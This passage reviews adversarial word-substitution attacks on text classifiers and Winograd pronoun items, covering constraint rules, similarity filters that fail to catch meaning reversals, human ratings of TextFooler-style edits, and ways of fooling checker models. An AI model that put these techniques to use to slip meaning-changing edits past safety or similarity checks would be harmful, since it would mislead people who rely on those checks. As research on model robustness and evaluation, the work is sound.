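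The graph of the Sid sentence contains two events. The first is an explaining event that involves Sid, the theory and Mark, and the second is a failed attempt at convincing that involves "he" and "him". If the program leaves the pronouns unresolved, the twin's graph has the same shape and differs only in the label of one event. A rule that compares shapes therefore accepts the twin, while one that compares labels rejects it but may also reject changing "convince" to "persuade", which keeps the answer.

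The program could instead replace "he" and "him" with Sid and Mark in the graph, so that comparing the graphs tests the answer directly. But it would have to resolve the pronouns first, so this rule is no more reliable than asking a second model.

Rewording this sentence can change the answer even when the situation stays the same. The clumsy version "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't be convinced by him" describes the same event, in which Sid fails to convince Mark, but "he" now refers to Mark instead of Sid. The recorded answer therefore still holds if the item asks who failed to convince whom, but not if it asks who "he" is.

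### Pronouns and connectives

Freezing the pronouns doesn't exclude the twin, which has the same three ("his", "he" and "him"), but it does help keep both candidates possible as answers. Levesque and colleagues require a pronoun that suits both candidates, and Lo and colleagues specify that it must agree with both in gender and number.

Editing a candidate or the pronoun can break agreement, so a rule has to check the pronoun against both candidates. If the pronoun agrees only with the recorded answer, the label is valid, but a model can find the answer from grammar alone. If it agrees only with the other candidate, the label is wrong. If it agrees with neither, the item has no answer. If it agrees with both, the answer depends on the meaning of the sentence, which the edit may have changed.

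Translation can introduce gender cues that give away the answer. In French, "trophée" (trophy) is masculine and "valise" (suitcase) is feminine, so a pronoun can reveal which of them is too big. The 2020 review by Kocijan and colleagues reports that the French and Portuguese translators changed the content of some items to avoid such cues. The Portuguese translators dropped eight sentences.

Freezing pronouns also rules out some harmless edits. *WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) revised a set of sentences about people identified by occupation or by a role such as "customer". In "The cashier told the customer that his card was declined," the card is the customer's, and changing "his" to "her" does not alter that.

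Singular "they" is riskier. Gautam and colleagues found that 17% of the older sentences needed changes to fit it, because "he was" has to become "they were". It can also refer to both people at once. When an advisor and a student discuss "their" future, the future may belong to both. The Sid sentence would have the same problem if it used "They couldn't convince them".

The cashier sentence has a partner containing "his shift ended soon", where "his" refers to the cashier. The two sentences are identical up to and including the pronoun, so keeping all of that text unchanged still wouldn't guarantee the same answer. Gautam and colleagues wrote programs to check the structure of their sentences, but relied on people to check that each pronoun had one correct antecedent. An annotator who had not written the sentences confirmed this for 98.2% of them.

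Freezing the connective prevents reversals like the one in the item about the door and the window. Changing "because" to "although" in "Pete envies Martin because he is very successful" also reverses the answer, making Pete the successful one. In the Sid sentence, "but" signals that the explanation didn't have the effect Sid wanted. With "because", the explanation might be Sid's second attempt to convince Mark, or his response to Mark's failure to convince him, so the answer is no longer clear.

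### Why the rules are neither sufficient nor necessary

Suppose an attack must keep every name, pronoun and connective, preserve agreement, and match the original in parts of speech and parse tree. Let x be the Sid sentence and x′ its twin.

1. The only difference between x and x′ is that "understand" replaces "convince".
2. Neither word is a name, pronoun or connective, and both are verbs that fit the same place in the tree. So x′ passes every rule.
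3. c(x) = Sid and c(x′) = Mark.

The rules are therefore not sufficient, even together. Adding more rules about the words that the twins share can't help, because any such rule that accepts the unedited sentence, as a sensible rule must, also accepts its twin. Only a rule that covers the special word can exclude the twin. The existing rules happen to do this for some items, where the special word is a name, like Ovid, or a connective, like "because".

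Two counterexamples show that the rules are not necessary for preserving meaning. "Emma explained her theory to Claire but she couldn't convince her" breaks the rules on names and pronouns, yet the answer is still the person who explains the theory, now Emma instead of Sid. "The theory was explained to Mark by Sid but he couldn't convince him" breaks the rule on parse trees, but "he" is still most naturally Sid, since the person who explains a theory is usually the one trying to convince. This second example is less certain because the passive puts Mark before Sid, which may lead some readers to choose Mark, and a similar change reverses the answer to the councilmen sentence.

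Unnecessary strictness doesn't produce wrong labels, but it prevents an attack from finding some real faults, such as reliance on a particular name.

### Freezing the special word

Freezing "convince" as well prevents edits from producing the twin, but it doesn't close the gap, because the answer also depends on other words.

If the attack follows all the rules so far and also leaves other function words such as "to" unchanged, it can edit only "explained" and "theory". Changing "theory" to "doubt" gives "Sid explained his doubt to Mark but he couldn't convince him." This could mean that Sid couldn't get Mark to share the doubt, or that Mark couldn't talk Sid out of it. Changing "explained" to "confessed" as well makes the second reading more natural, so the answer changes from Sid to Mark even though the special word stays the same.

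A good synonym list would not offer "doubt" for "theory", but the rules on names, syntax and pronouns do nothing to prevent that substitution.

Levesque and colleagues' repaired version of the Frank item begins "Frank felt vindicated when his longtime rival Bill revealed that he was the winner". They advise including the rivalry to make it more apparent that Frank won. Changing only "rival" to "partner" means the winner could be either man, even though the sentence keeps its special word, "vindicated".

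To close the gap by freezing words, somebody would have to identify every word on which the answer depends. That requires judging what the answer would be after each possible edit. The exact-in-the-ball definition requires the same knowledge, and the rules were supposed to make it unnecessary. Freezing the whole sentence would guarantee that the label stays the same, but an attacker could then make no edits.

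A more useful approach is to have a person approve substitutes for each item, such as "persuade" for "convince". This works for single edits, but the person must also check combinations, because two substitutes that are harmless alone may change the answer together.

### Why similarity is a weak safeguard

Most attacks use a similarity score instead of a human judge. Chiang and Lee tested how well the similarity of word vectors separates true synonyms from bad substitutes, using words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles. They counted a substitute as a true synonym only if WordNet, a dictionary database, listed it as one for the word's sense in that sentence. On their scale, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

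The score for antonyms was an excellent 0.980, which is unsurprising because these vectors were designed to push antonyms apart. The score was only 0.627 for synonyms of the wrong sense, and 0.433 for other forms of the same word, such as "convinced" for "convince". The last score means that these forms tended to look more similar to the original word than true synonyms did.

Catching antonyms is of limited use on Winograd items, because special words needn't be opposites. Levesque and colleagues give the pairs "successful" and "available", and "repeat" and "answer". "Convince" and "understand" aren't opposites either. They also point out that "give" and "receive" occur in very similar contexts, though swapping them changes whether Joan thanks Susan for help that Susan had given or for help that Joan had received. Uncorrected vectors learned from context will tend to place such words close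 together.

A filter on substitute words has to remove many candidates, because few of them are synonyms of the original word. Among the 30 nearest words to each replaced word, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms of the right sense and about 27 words that were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. Some of those 27 might still be acceptable in context, since WordNet doesn't list every usable substitute.

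Comparing whole sentences is no better. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the sentence similarity score fell about as much as when they used synonyms. Even when they replaced ten words with random common words, the average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Attacks often set the minimum score at around 0.85 or lower.

Li and colleagues compared 29 models that turn sentences into vectors. They paired each original sentence with a true paraphrase and a version with a changed meaning, and kept only changed versions that a separate model confidently judged to contradict the original. The changed version scored at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase did in 20.84% of cases with two roles swapped and 30.96% of cases with an antonym. In these cases, no similarity threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the changed version.

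Frias (2026) argues in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that reversing an instruction often takes a single word, while rewording it faithfully changes most of them, so a score based on wording will rank the reversal as closer. The Sid sentence fits this pattern. It and its twin share 10 of the 12 distinct words across the two sentences, an overlap of 0.83. "Sid told Mark about his idea, yet he failed to persuade him" keeps the answer but shares only 6 of 17 distinct words with the original, an overlap of 0.35.

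Frias audited a working filter meant to block rewrites that changed an instruction. It caught none of 56 harmful changes. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608, above the filter's threshold of 0.60.

This evidence is indirect because the audit concerned instructions, not pronouns. The test sets were also small and had a single annotator. The vectors do contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best models separated them fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. But the best threshold changed with the amount of overlap, which a filter with one fixed threshold can't account for.

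### What the rules cost

Each frozen word reduces the number of texts the attack can try. Suppose each of the 11 words in the Sid sentence has 10 possible substitutes. Each unfrozen word then has 11 options, counting the original word, so n unfrozen words give 11ⁿ possible texts, one of which is the original. The rules in the table are cumulative from top to bottom.

| Rule added | Words it freezes | Words left | Possible texts |
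|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11 | 11¹¹ ≈ 285 billion |
| Names | Sid, Mark | 9 | 11⁹ ≈ 2.4 billion |
| Pronouns | his, he, him | 6 | 11⁶ ≈ 1.8 million |
| Function words | to, but, couldn't | 3 | 11³ = 1,331 |
| Special word | convince | 2 | 11² = 121 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because "to" doesn't have ten plausible substitutes and most of the 285 billion texts would be gibberish. The loss is also smaller for an attack like TextFooler, which works through the words one at a time instead of trying every combination. With 10 substitutes per word, it would test at most 110 edited texts without any rules and 20 with all of them.

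Even the last 121 texts aren't guaranteed to keep the answer. If the substitutes include "confessed" and "doubt", one of the texts reverses it.

Consistent renaming restores much of the lost variety with little risk. Using a pool of 100 ordinary men's names, a program can replace Sid and Mark in 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways, and the correct answer is always the man who explained the theory.

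## Attack experiments: success rates and human ratings

When researchers tighten the constraints on a word-substitution attack until people agree that its edits keep the meaning, most of its successes disappear. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on TextFooler in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They attacked BERT, which is now an old model, so their success rates don't describe current models. Their design is still useful because they changed the constraints, kept the search the same, and asked people to rate the results.

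### How people rated the edits

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts each from IMDB and MR, which contain film reviews, and Yelp, which contains business reviews. They also tested GeneticAttack, a synonym-swapping program that repeatedly combines and alters its best edits, on IMDB reviews. For each attack and collection, they drew 100 successful edits at random and paid ten online workers to rate each one. The workers saw both texts and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a meaning-preserving edit.

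Workers were on average unsure about TextFooler's edits (3.28) and leaned towards "disagree" on GeneticAttack's (2.70). In one edit, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and the attack counted this as an error, though few readers would take the new sentence as praise.

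The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and a Winograd sentence and its twin would get very high ratings on that question. Even with the better wording, the workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common rating.

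The grammar checker LanguageTool also found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Workers shown a shuffled mix of real and TextFooler-edited MR reviews told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Success after tightening the constraints

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with the same search but stricter constraints. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum word-vector similarity at 0.9. Keeping that minimum, they produced edits at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had people rate 100 edits at each threshold, and chose 0.98. They also rejected any edit that added errors detected by LanguageTool.

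The sentence threshold of 0.98 applies to a different sentence-comparison model from TextFooler's, so the two attacks' thresholds aren't directly comparable.

| Collection | Task | Success with TextFooler's constraints | Success with TFAdjusted's | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
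| MR | Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | Entailment | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| MNLI | Entailment | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

In the entailment tasks, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Morris and colleagues reasonably concluded that BERT was fairly robust to synonym swaps that actually preserve meaning and grammar, but an average rating near 4 still allows many individual edits to score lower. The workers rated whether the meaning had survived, not whether the edited review was favourable, so their ratings are indirect evidence about label validity.

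Some of the remaining successes clearly have valid labels. One review begins "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." When TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films", BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. The review is still negative, so this is a real error by BERT. The same kind of edit is riskier in a Winograd sentence, because a candidate made plural can no longer agree with a singular pronoun.

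LanguageTool detected no new grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's outputs. Chiang and Lee later read the outputs and found that many substitutions were ungrammatical verb forms. A very high similarity threshold favours other forms of the same word, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors.

Developers also use attack outputs as training data to make a model harder to fool. TextFooler produced 7,382 successful edits from the 9,595 reviews in the MR training set, while TFAdjusted produced only 825. Adding TextFooler's edits slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, and adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Invalid labels could explain the difference, but so could TextFooler's much larger number of edits. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack, which contradicts the improvement Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler.

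### Removing one constraint at a time

Morris and colleagues removed each constraint in turn from TFAdjusted to find out which one lowered the attack success rate most. The table gives the success rates.

| Constraint removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Word-vector limit | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
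| Grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

The limit on word vectors reduced the attack success rate by far the most. The grammar check reduced it by less than two percentage points in every collection, partly because the other two constraints had already removed many of the edits it would have caught.

People did not rate the additional successes, so it isn't clear how many were invalid. On Yelp, dropping the word-vector limit raised the success rate by 69.3 percentage points. The limit may have mostly blocked edits that changed the review's meaning, or it may have hidden real faults in the model by blocking harmless edits. The low ratings for TextFooler's own edits suggest that many of the additional ones were bad, but TextFooler had a looser sentence test and no grammar check, so its ratings don't necessarily apply to them.

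### Constraints matter more than the search

TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, but it also had looser constraints, so either a better search or the looser constraints could explain the difference. Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both searches on 1,000 MR reviews under each set of constraints.

| Constraints | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
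|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

GeneticAttack's search was slightly better under both sets, though it needed far more queries to the model: about 4,432 per text against 27 under the strict constraints. Switching the search changed success by less than four percentage points, while switching the constraints changed it by more than 80. (The 91.1% doesn't match the 86.6% that the same paper gives for TextFooler on MR elsewhere, but the gap is small beside an 80-point difference.)

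A newly published attack may therefore have a higher success rate only because it allows worse edits. This would be especially easy to miss with Winograd items, where permitting one more word can let the attack produce the item's twin.

### How many of the substitutes are synonyms

Most proposed substitutes are poor to begin with. Chiang and Lee examined four common ways of finding them.

Ren and colleagues' attack pools WordNet synonyms for every sense of a word. In the review "I highly recommend it", "commend" is an acceptable substitute for "recommend". WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate", but these belong to a different sense, as when a travel agent recommends not travelling.

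Chiang and Lee checked the 26,600 words that this attack replaced in 4,140 successfully edited news articles. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the right sense of the word, while 75.4% were synonyms for a wrong sense and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. The attack succeeded on 57.25% of the full test set of 7,600 articles, which is less impressive given that it could use synonyms for the wrong sense.

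The other three methods propose a ranked list of words for each position. Chiang and Lee counted what the top 30 contained, on average:

| Method | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word vectors (used by TextFooler) | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT fills in a blank | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
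| BERT predicts the word with the original visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Filling in a blank looks particularly unsuitable for Winograd sentences, because BERT predicts words that fit the context without seeing the original word, and schema writers choose the two special words so that both fit the same context.

Word-vector similarity is good at screening out random words and antonyms but poor at catching wrong-sense synonyms, the largest group in Ren and colleagues' attack. Sentence similarity doesn't make up for this. Chiang and Lee measured how well the scores separate valid from invalid swaps, so their results don't show what share of invalid swaps would pass a particular attack's filters.

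The 75.4% figure is also not the share of wrong labels. An automatic tool chose the sense of each word and presumably made some mistakes. More importantly, an article about football is still about football after several clumsy substitutions. A Winograd answer often depends on one word, so the same error rate would probably make more Winograd labels wrong.

### When the checker makes the mistake

Many attacks use a second model to check that an edit keeps the meaning. If the checker wrongly approves an edit, the attack can count the target model's correct answer as a mistake. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from an entailment task. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side," and the attack changes the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down." The target correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction.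 But the checker gives the two versions a similarity score of 0.93, so a typical attack would record the new answer as an error.

Morris calls an edit that fools the target and really does keep the meaning a *first-order* adversarial example. An edit that fools the checker is a *second-order* one, whatever the target does with it. To measure how easily a checker can be fooled, he draws a *constraint robustness curve*:

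1. Choose a similarity threshold ε.
2. Attack the target by replacing words with dictionary synonyms, accepting only edits whose similarity to the original is at least ε. Record the success rate as the first-order rate.
3. Attack the checker itself by replacing words with antonyms. An edit succeeds if at least three words have changed and the similarity is still at least ε. Record this success rate as the second-order rate.
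4. Repeat for many values of ε, and plot the first-order rate against the second-order rate.

A good checker lets in many useful edits before it lets in bad ones, so its curve rises early. Morris summarises the curve with a score:

score = area under the curve ÷ (highest first-order rate × highest second-order rate).

The division keeps the score between 0 and 1. In his example, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.105 ÷ (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5.

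Morris compared two checkers on nine target models, three for each of three collections, with 100 texts per attack. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each text into one vector and which TextFooler also uses, scored between 0.383 and 0.730. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, scored between 0.290 and 0.590. Neither checker was especially good. The sentence encoder scored higher in all nine cases, although one was nearly a tie (0.383 against 0.382).

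At any threshold, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones. Morris took this to suggest that most published adversarial examples may be real faults in the target. But his procedure counts every success of the synonym attack as first-order, with no human check that the meaning survived. The synonyms came from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee found that an attack using WordNet mostly substituted synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, so the first-order rate is probably too high.

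He also cites human studies in which attacks supposedly preserved meaning about 65% of the time. His joint study with Lifland reports an average rating of 3.28 out of 5 for TextFooler, which is 65.6% of the maximum. If the 65% figure comes from that rating, it is an average score rather than the share of texts that kept their meaning.

The ranking of the two checkers may also differ for Winograd items. The attack on the checker had to change at least three words, while Winograd twins can differ by one word. In a separate test on pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, BERTScore did better than the sentence encoder (0.662 against 0.608, where 0.5 is chance). Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words and the sentence encoder is better at detecting larger ones.

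### Valid success

A raw success rate combines real faults with edits that spoiled the label. The two can be separated by multiplying:

valid success = raw success × share of successes with valid labels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 200 Winograd items correctly before any edits. A loose attack makes it err on 150 of them, and human raters judge the label still valid for 36 of the edited sentences. A strict attack makes it err on 50, and the raters judge the label still valid for 46.

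| | Raw success | Share with valid labels | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose attack | 150/200 = 75% | 36/150 = 24% | 18% |
| Strict attack | 50/200 = 25% | 46/50 = 92% | 23% |

The loose attack has three times the raw success rate of the strict one but finds fewer real faults. Its constraints permit every edit that the strict ones do, but most attacks stop at their first success. If the first edit that changes the model's answer also turns the item into its twin, the attack misses any later valid edit that would have worked too. The valid success rate therefore depends on the attack and is a lower limit on the share of items where the model has a fault. An experimenter could raise it by discarding invalid successes and continuing the search.

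Checking only a sample of the successes also introduces sampling error. If a share q of n checked successes is valid, the standard error of q is about √(q(1 − q)/n). With 50 checked texts and q = 0.7, this is 0.065, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

### Ratings of newer attacks

Recent attacks still have high success rates and mixed ratings. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for when the attacker sees only the model's chosen label and can query it very few times, as few as 50 for a short film review. It compares this attack with four older ones of the same type. All five start from the same kind of random edit that already fools the model and then try to improve the text, so they have the same raw success rate and differ only in the quality of the text they return.

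Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the edited texts and counted how often its label matched the recorded one. This match rate is a rough substitute for label validity, so we can use it to estimate valid success. The table compares LBA with HLA, the oldest of the other four, when both attacked BERT with the smallest number of queries. AG is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

| Collection | Raw success, both attacks | GPT-4o agrees with label: HLA | GPT-4o agrees with label: LBA | Estimated valid success: HLA | Estimated valid success: LBA |
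|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 90.7% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 55% | 60% |
| AG | 78.0% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 62% | 68% |
| Yelp | 97.1% | 92.6% | 94.7% | 90% | 92% |
| IMDB | 87.3% | 61.0% | 91.9% | 53% | 80% |

On IMDB, the raw success rate does not show a difference of 27 percentage points. MR has much lower agreement than Yelp for both attacks. MR reviews average 20 words, compared with 152 for Yelp, so each changed word matters more and fewer words remain to show what the reviewer thought. Winograd sentences are even shorter than MR reviews.

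GPT-4o matched the recorded label on only 91.5% of the unedited MR reviews, so some of the disagreement is ordinary error. The attack may also cause some of it. Guo and colleagues also attacked a small GPT-4o model, changing its label on 71.7% of the MR reviews it had classified correctly. The texts in the table were aimed at BERT, but an edit that fools BERT might also fool GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's disagreement would then look like evidence that the label was invalid.

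The human check is therefore more informative. Ten volunteers labelled 50 edited texts from each attack and collection. The attacks used somewhat more queries to make these texts. The volunteers' labels matched the recorded ones 70.4% of the time for LBA on MR and 90.6% on IMDB. For the four older attacks, agreement on MR was between 62.8% and 67.5%. With 50 texts each, differences of a few points could be chance. An average of 70% could mean that 70% of the texts kept a clear label and the rest reversed it, or that most texts became ambiguous and split the readers. These cases need different fixes, so studies should report the votes for each text.

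Guo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood each text. For news articles edited by LBA, GPT-4o agreed with the topic label 87.4% of the time but reported full understanding only 15.5% of the time. The topic of a news article can be obvious even when the text is badly garbled, but a Winograd sentence in that state probably has no clear answer.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter et al., 2025) reports a larger gap between automatic scores and human ratings. For nearly every classifier tested, the attack changed the verdict on nearly every text. In a shared competition, people rated a sample of the attack's outputs and found that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The automatic meaning score was 0.84 out of 1 for the same task and the model that most of the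 rated samples targeted.

These ratings were the lowest in that round of the competition, so they don't represent attacks in general. All the rated texts came from a fact-checking task, and 96% were aimed at one model that had already been trained to resist attacks. The ratings also measure whether a text kept its meaning, not whether its label is still correct. A false claim can change its meaning and still be false, so the share of texts with correct labels could be well above 7%. It is unlikely to be above 70%, since the nonsensical texts have no clear answer.

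*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) compared word substitution with whole-sentence rewriting on Bangla sentiment tasks. The target models had already been trained on adversarial texts. The two established word-substitution attacks succeeded 54.2% and 32.1% of the time. Translating the text into English and back succeeded 21.5% of the time, and paraphrasing 15.3%. Ahmed and colleagues say rewriting succeeded less often because it gives up some strength to preserve meaning. This may be right, but they tested meaning only with a similarity threshold and had no human ratings. They acknowledge that one of the successful paraphrases they print changed the meaning.

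### Attacks that require equivalent meaning

Since 2025, several attacks have replaced similarity thresholds with the stricter requirement that the original and altered texts mean the same thing. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with two maths questions that look almost identical. The answer to "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" is 12, but if the equation is "24 = 3p", the answer is 8. Changing 2 to 3 changes the correct answer, as changing the special word does in a Winograd sentence.

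SECA attacks models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. One language model proposes rewordings of the question. The attack keeps those that make a chosen wrong answer more likely, and a stronger model then compares each with the original question. It accepts a rewording only if all five of these conditions hold:

- Each version implies the other.
- The new version adds no information beyond the original question and its answer options.
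- It leaves out nothing essential.
- It keeps the meaning.
- It has the same correct answer.

The last condition tests label validity directly, which most older attacks never did. Liang and colleagues make the judgment easier by telling the checking model the correct answer to the original question. This helps with questions that require difficult general knowledge, but with pronouns it might bias the model toward a reading that fits the given answer.

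*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a similar rule for questions about a supplied document. An attack counts as successful only if the document supported the model's answer to the original question but not its answer to the reworded one, and a judge model found that the two questions imply each other. On documents containing deliberately false facts, an adapted version of SECA succeeded on 70.3% of the questions that GPT-5-mini had first answered faithfully. On two other collections, the rate was about 25%. The model's failures included refusals to answer as well as invented facts.

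Attacks that replaced individual words did poorly under this rule. Across five small open models and three collections, one such attack succeeded at most 27.3% of the time and another at most 10.7%, while the adapted SECA succeeded between 14.6% and 60.7% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues found the opposite order when they used only a similarity threshold. The two studies used different languages, tasks and models, so they don't settle the matter, but the pattern is what one would expect if many successful word swaps rely on a loose test of meaning.

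The judge is not perfect. Sharma and colleagues had two people check 150 examples and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The judge's kappa with the two people was 0.680 and 0.639 on whether the questions were equivalent, and 0.799 and 0.860 on whether the answer was supported. If chance agreement were 50%, the equivalence values would mean that the judge disagreed with one person on 16% of examples and with the other on 18%. Label validity depends on equivalence, which was the harder of the two judgments.

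Some of the printed examples also look doubtful. One attack changed "total number of shares of common stock" in a question to "total number per share of common stock", and the model replied that it could not answer. That reply seems reasonable, because the changed question no longer makes sense.

The highest success rates in the study mostly came from an attack that leaves the question unchanged and adds up to three tokens (words or fragments of words) at the end. Sharma and colleagues treat these additions as neutral. After one of them, a stray "A", the model listed lettered options as if the question were multiple choice. A person can still understand the original question, but the edit tests how a model handles stray text more than how it handles paraphrase.

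### What a model judge can certify

Researchers can use a language model to ask the same question about thousands of edited texts, then measure how often people agree with its answers. Together, these results are enough to estimate the share of valid labels in a large set, but not to confirm that a particular label is valid. The estimate can also be poor if the model's accuracy was measured on a different kind of text.

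A hypothetical judge accepts 90% of valid edits and 10% of invalid ones. If half the edits that fool the target model are valid, then 90% of the edits the judge accepts are valid. But if the target is a better model that valid edits seldom fool, only one in ten of the edits that fool it might be valid. Out of 100 such edits, the judge accepts 9 of the 10 valid ones and 9 of the 90 invalid ones. Half of the accepted edits then have bad labels, even though the judge's accuracy hasn't changed.

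Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates. Let a be the share of valid edits that the judge accepts, b the share of invalid edits that it accepts, and p the share of all the attack's successes that it accepts. The share of successes with valid labels is then

q = (p − b) ÷ (a − b).

If the same judge accepts 60% of an attack's successes, q = (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 62.5%. The correction works only if people have measured a and b on outputs of that attack. An attack that retries until the judge accepts will tend to select outputs the judge wrongly accepts, so b is likely to be higher for its outputs than for ordinary paraphrases. Kappa can't replace a and b because it doesn't show whether the judge accepts too many outputs or too few.

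A judge asked whether two sentences imply each other would also misjudge some Winograd items, even if it answered that question perfectly. It would accept the rewording "he couldn't be convinced by him", although "he" now refers to Mark instead of Sid. It would reject a version with the names consistently changed, because a sentence about Paul and George doesn't follow from one about Sid and Mark.

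It is better to ask the judge whom the pronoun refers to in the edited sentence, with "unclear" as a possible answer, because the label records the pronoun's referent. People still need to check at least a sample of the items, including some that the judge rejects.

### From reviews to pronouns

Almost all of these experiments used sentiment, topic, entailment, fact-checking or question-answering tasks, so applying their results to Winograd items is an inference. The inference is stronger for some results than for others.

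Loose constraints will likely inflate success rates on Winograd items, since a single substitution can reverse the answer, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Sentiment usually depends on several words, so the share of valid labels for reviews is probably too optimistic for pronouns. Entailment is a closer comparison because one word can turn "follows" into "contradicts". The success rate on SNLI fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, but Morris and colleagues had people rate only the reviews, so there is no human evidence about how many of the lost successes were valid.

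Their thresholds can't be used for Winograd items either. They chose 0.9 and 0.98 because people agreed, on average, that the resulting edits kept the meaning of reviews. Someone attacking Winograd items would need to set new thresholds by having people resolve the pronoun, and might find that no threshold works.

None of the studies cited here ran an attack on Winograd items both with and without rules on names and pronouns. Such an experiment would follow the same plan as the removal of constraints from TFAdjusted. It would keep the items, target model and search fixed and run the attack with both rules, with each alone and with neither. People would then resolve the pronoun in every successful edit, which would give a raw and a valid success rate for each of the four settings.

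The experimenter would have to check for overlap between constraints. TextFooler's stopword list already prevents changes to pronouns, so turning off a separate pronoun rule would have no effect unless pronouns were also removed from the list.

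## Hand-edited Winograd sentences

Researchers have also edited the Winograd sentences by hand, choosing changes that should leave the correct answer known. Every model gets the same edited sentences, whereas an attack searches for edits that fool a particular model, so people need to check the labels only once. The results show how often an ordinary change of wording alters a model's answer.

### Swapping the candidates

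Trichelair and colleagues had a program swap the two candidates in every item, asked three native English speakers which results still worked, and kept only the 131 items that all three accepted, just under half of the collection. The three agreed almost perfectly (0.96 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two judges). Many of the other items failed because their candidates, like the ankles and the crutches, can't be swapped.

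Since the correct name changes with the swap, they measured a *consistency score*:

consistency = items where the model picks a different name after the swap ÷ all swapped items.

A model that looks only at the names scores 0%, and one that understands the sentences scores 100%. Random guessing gives about 50%.

| System | Accuracy before swap | Accuracy after swap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
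| Single language model | 54.96% | 54.20% | 56.49% |
| Ensemble of 14 language models | 63.36% | 53.43% | 44.27% |
| Small GPT-2, full scoring | 54.20% | 54.20% | 26.72% |
| Large GPT-2, partial scoring | 67.94% | 61.83% | 63.35% |

The ensemble is the 2018 system that scored 63.7% on the whole collection. On the 131 items, it answered 83 correctly before the swap and 70 afterwards, and it changed the name on 58. When a model changes the name, it is either right both times or wrong both times. When it keeps the name, it is right exactly once. The number of items it got right both times is therefore

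(83 + 70 − 73) ÷ 2 = 40,

where 73 is the number of items on which it kept the name. That is 31% of the items, and random guessing would give 25%.

The ten-point fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The ensemble went from right to wrong on 43 items and from wrong to right on 30. If swapping had no effect on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The low consistency score is much stronger evidence, since a model that understood the sentences would have changed its answer nearly every time.

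The small GPT-2 had the same accuracy before and after the swap, yet it chose the same name both times on 96 of the 131 items, so accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a model. The scoring method probably contributed, because full scoring puts each candidate in place of the pronoun and picks the more probable sentence, which favours common names wherever they appear. Partial scoring, which scores only the words after the inserted candidate, raised the same model's consistency to 48.85%.

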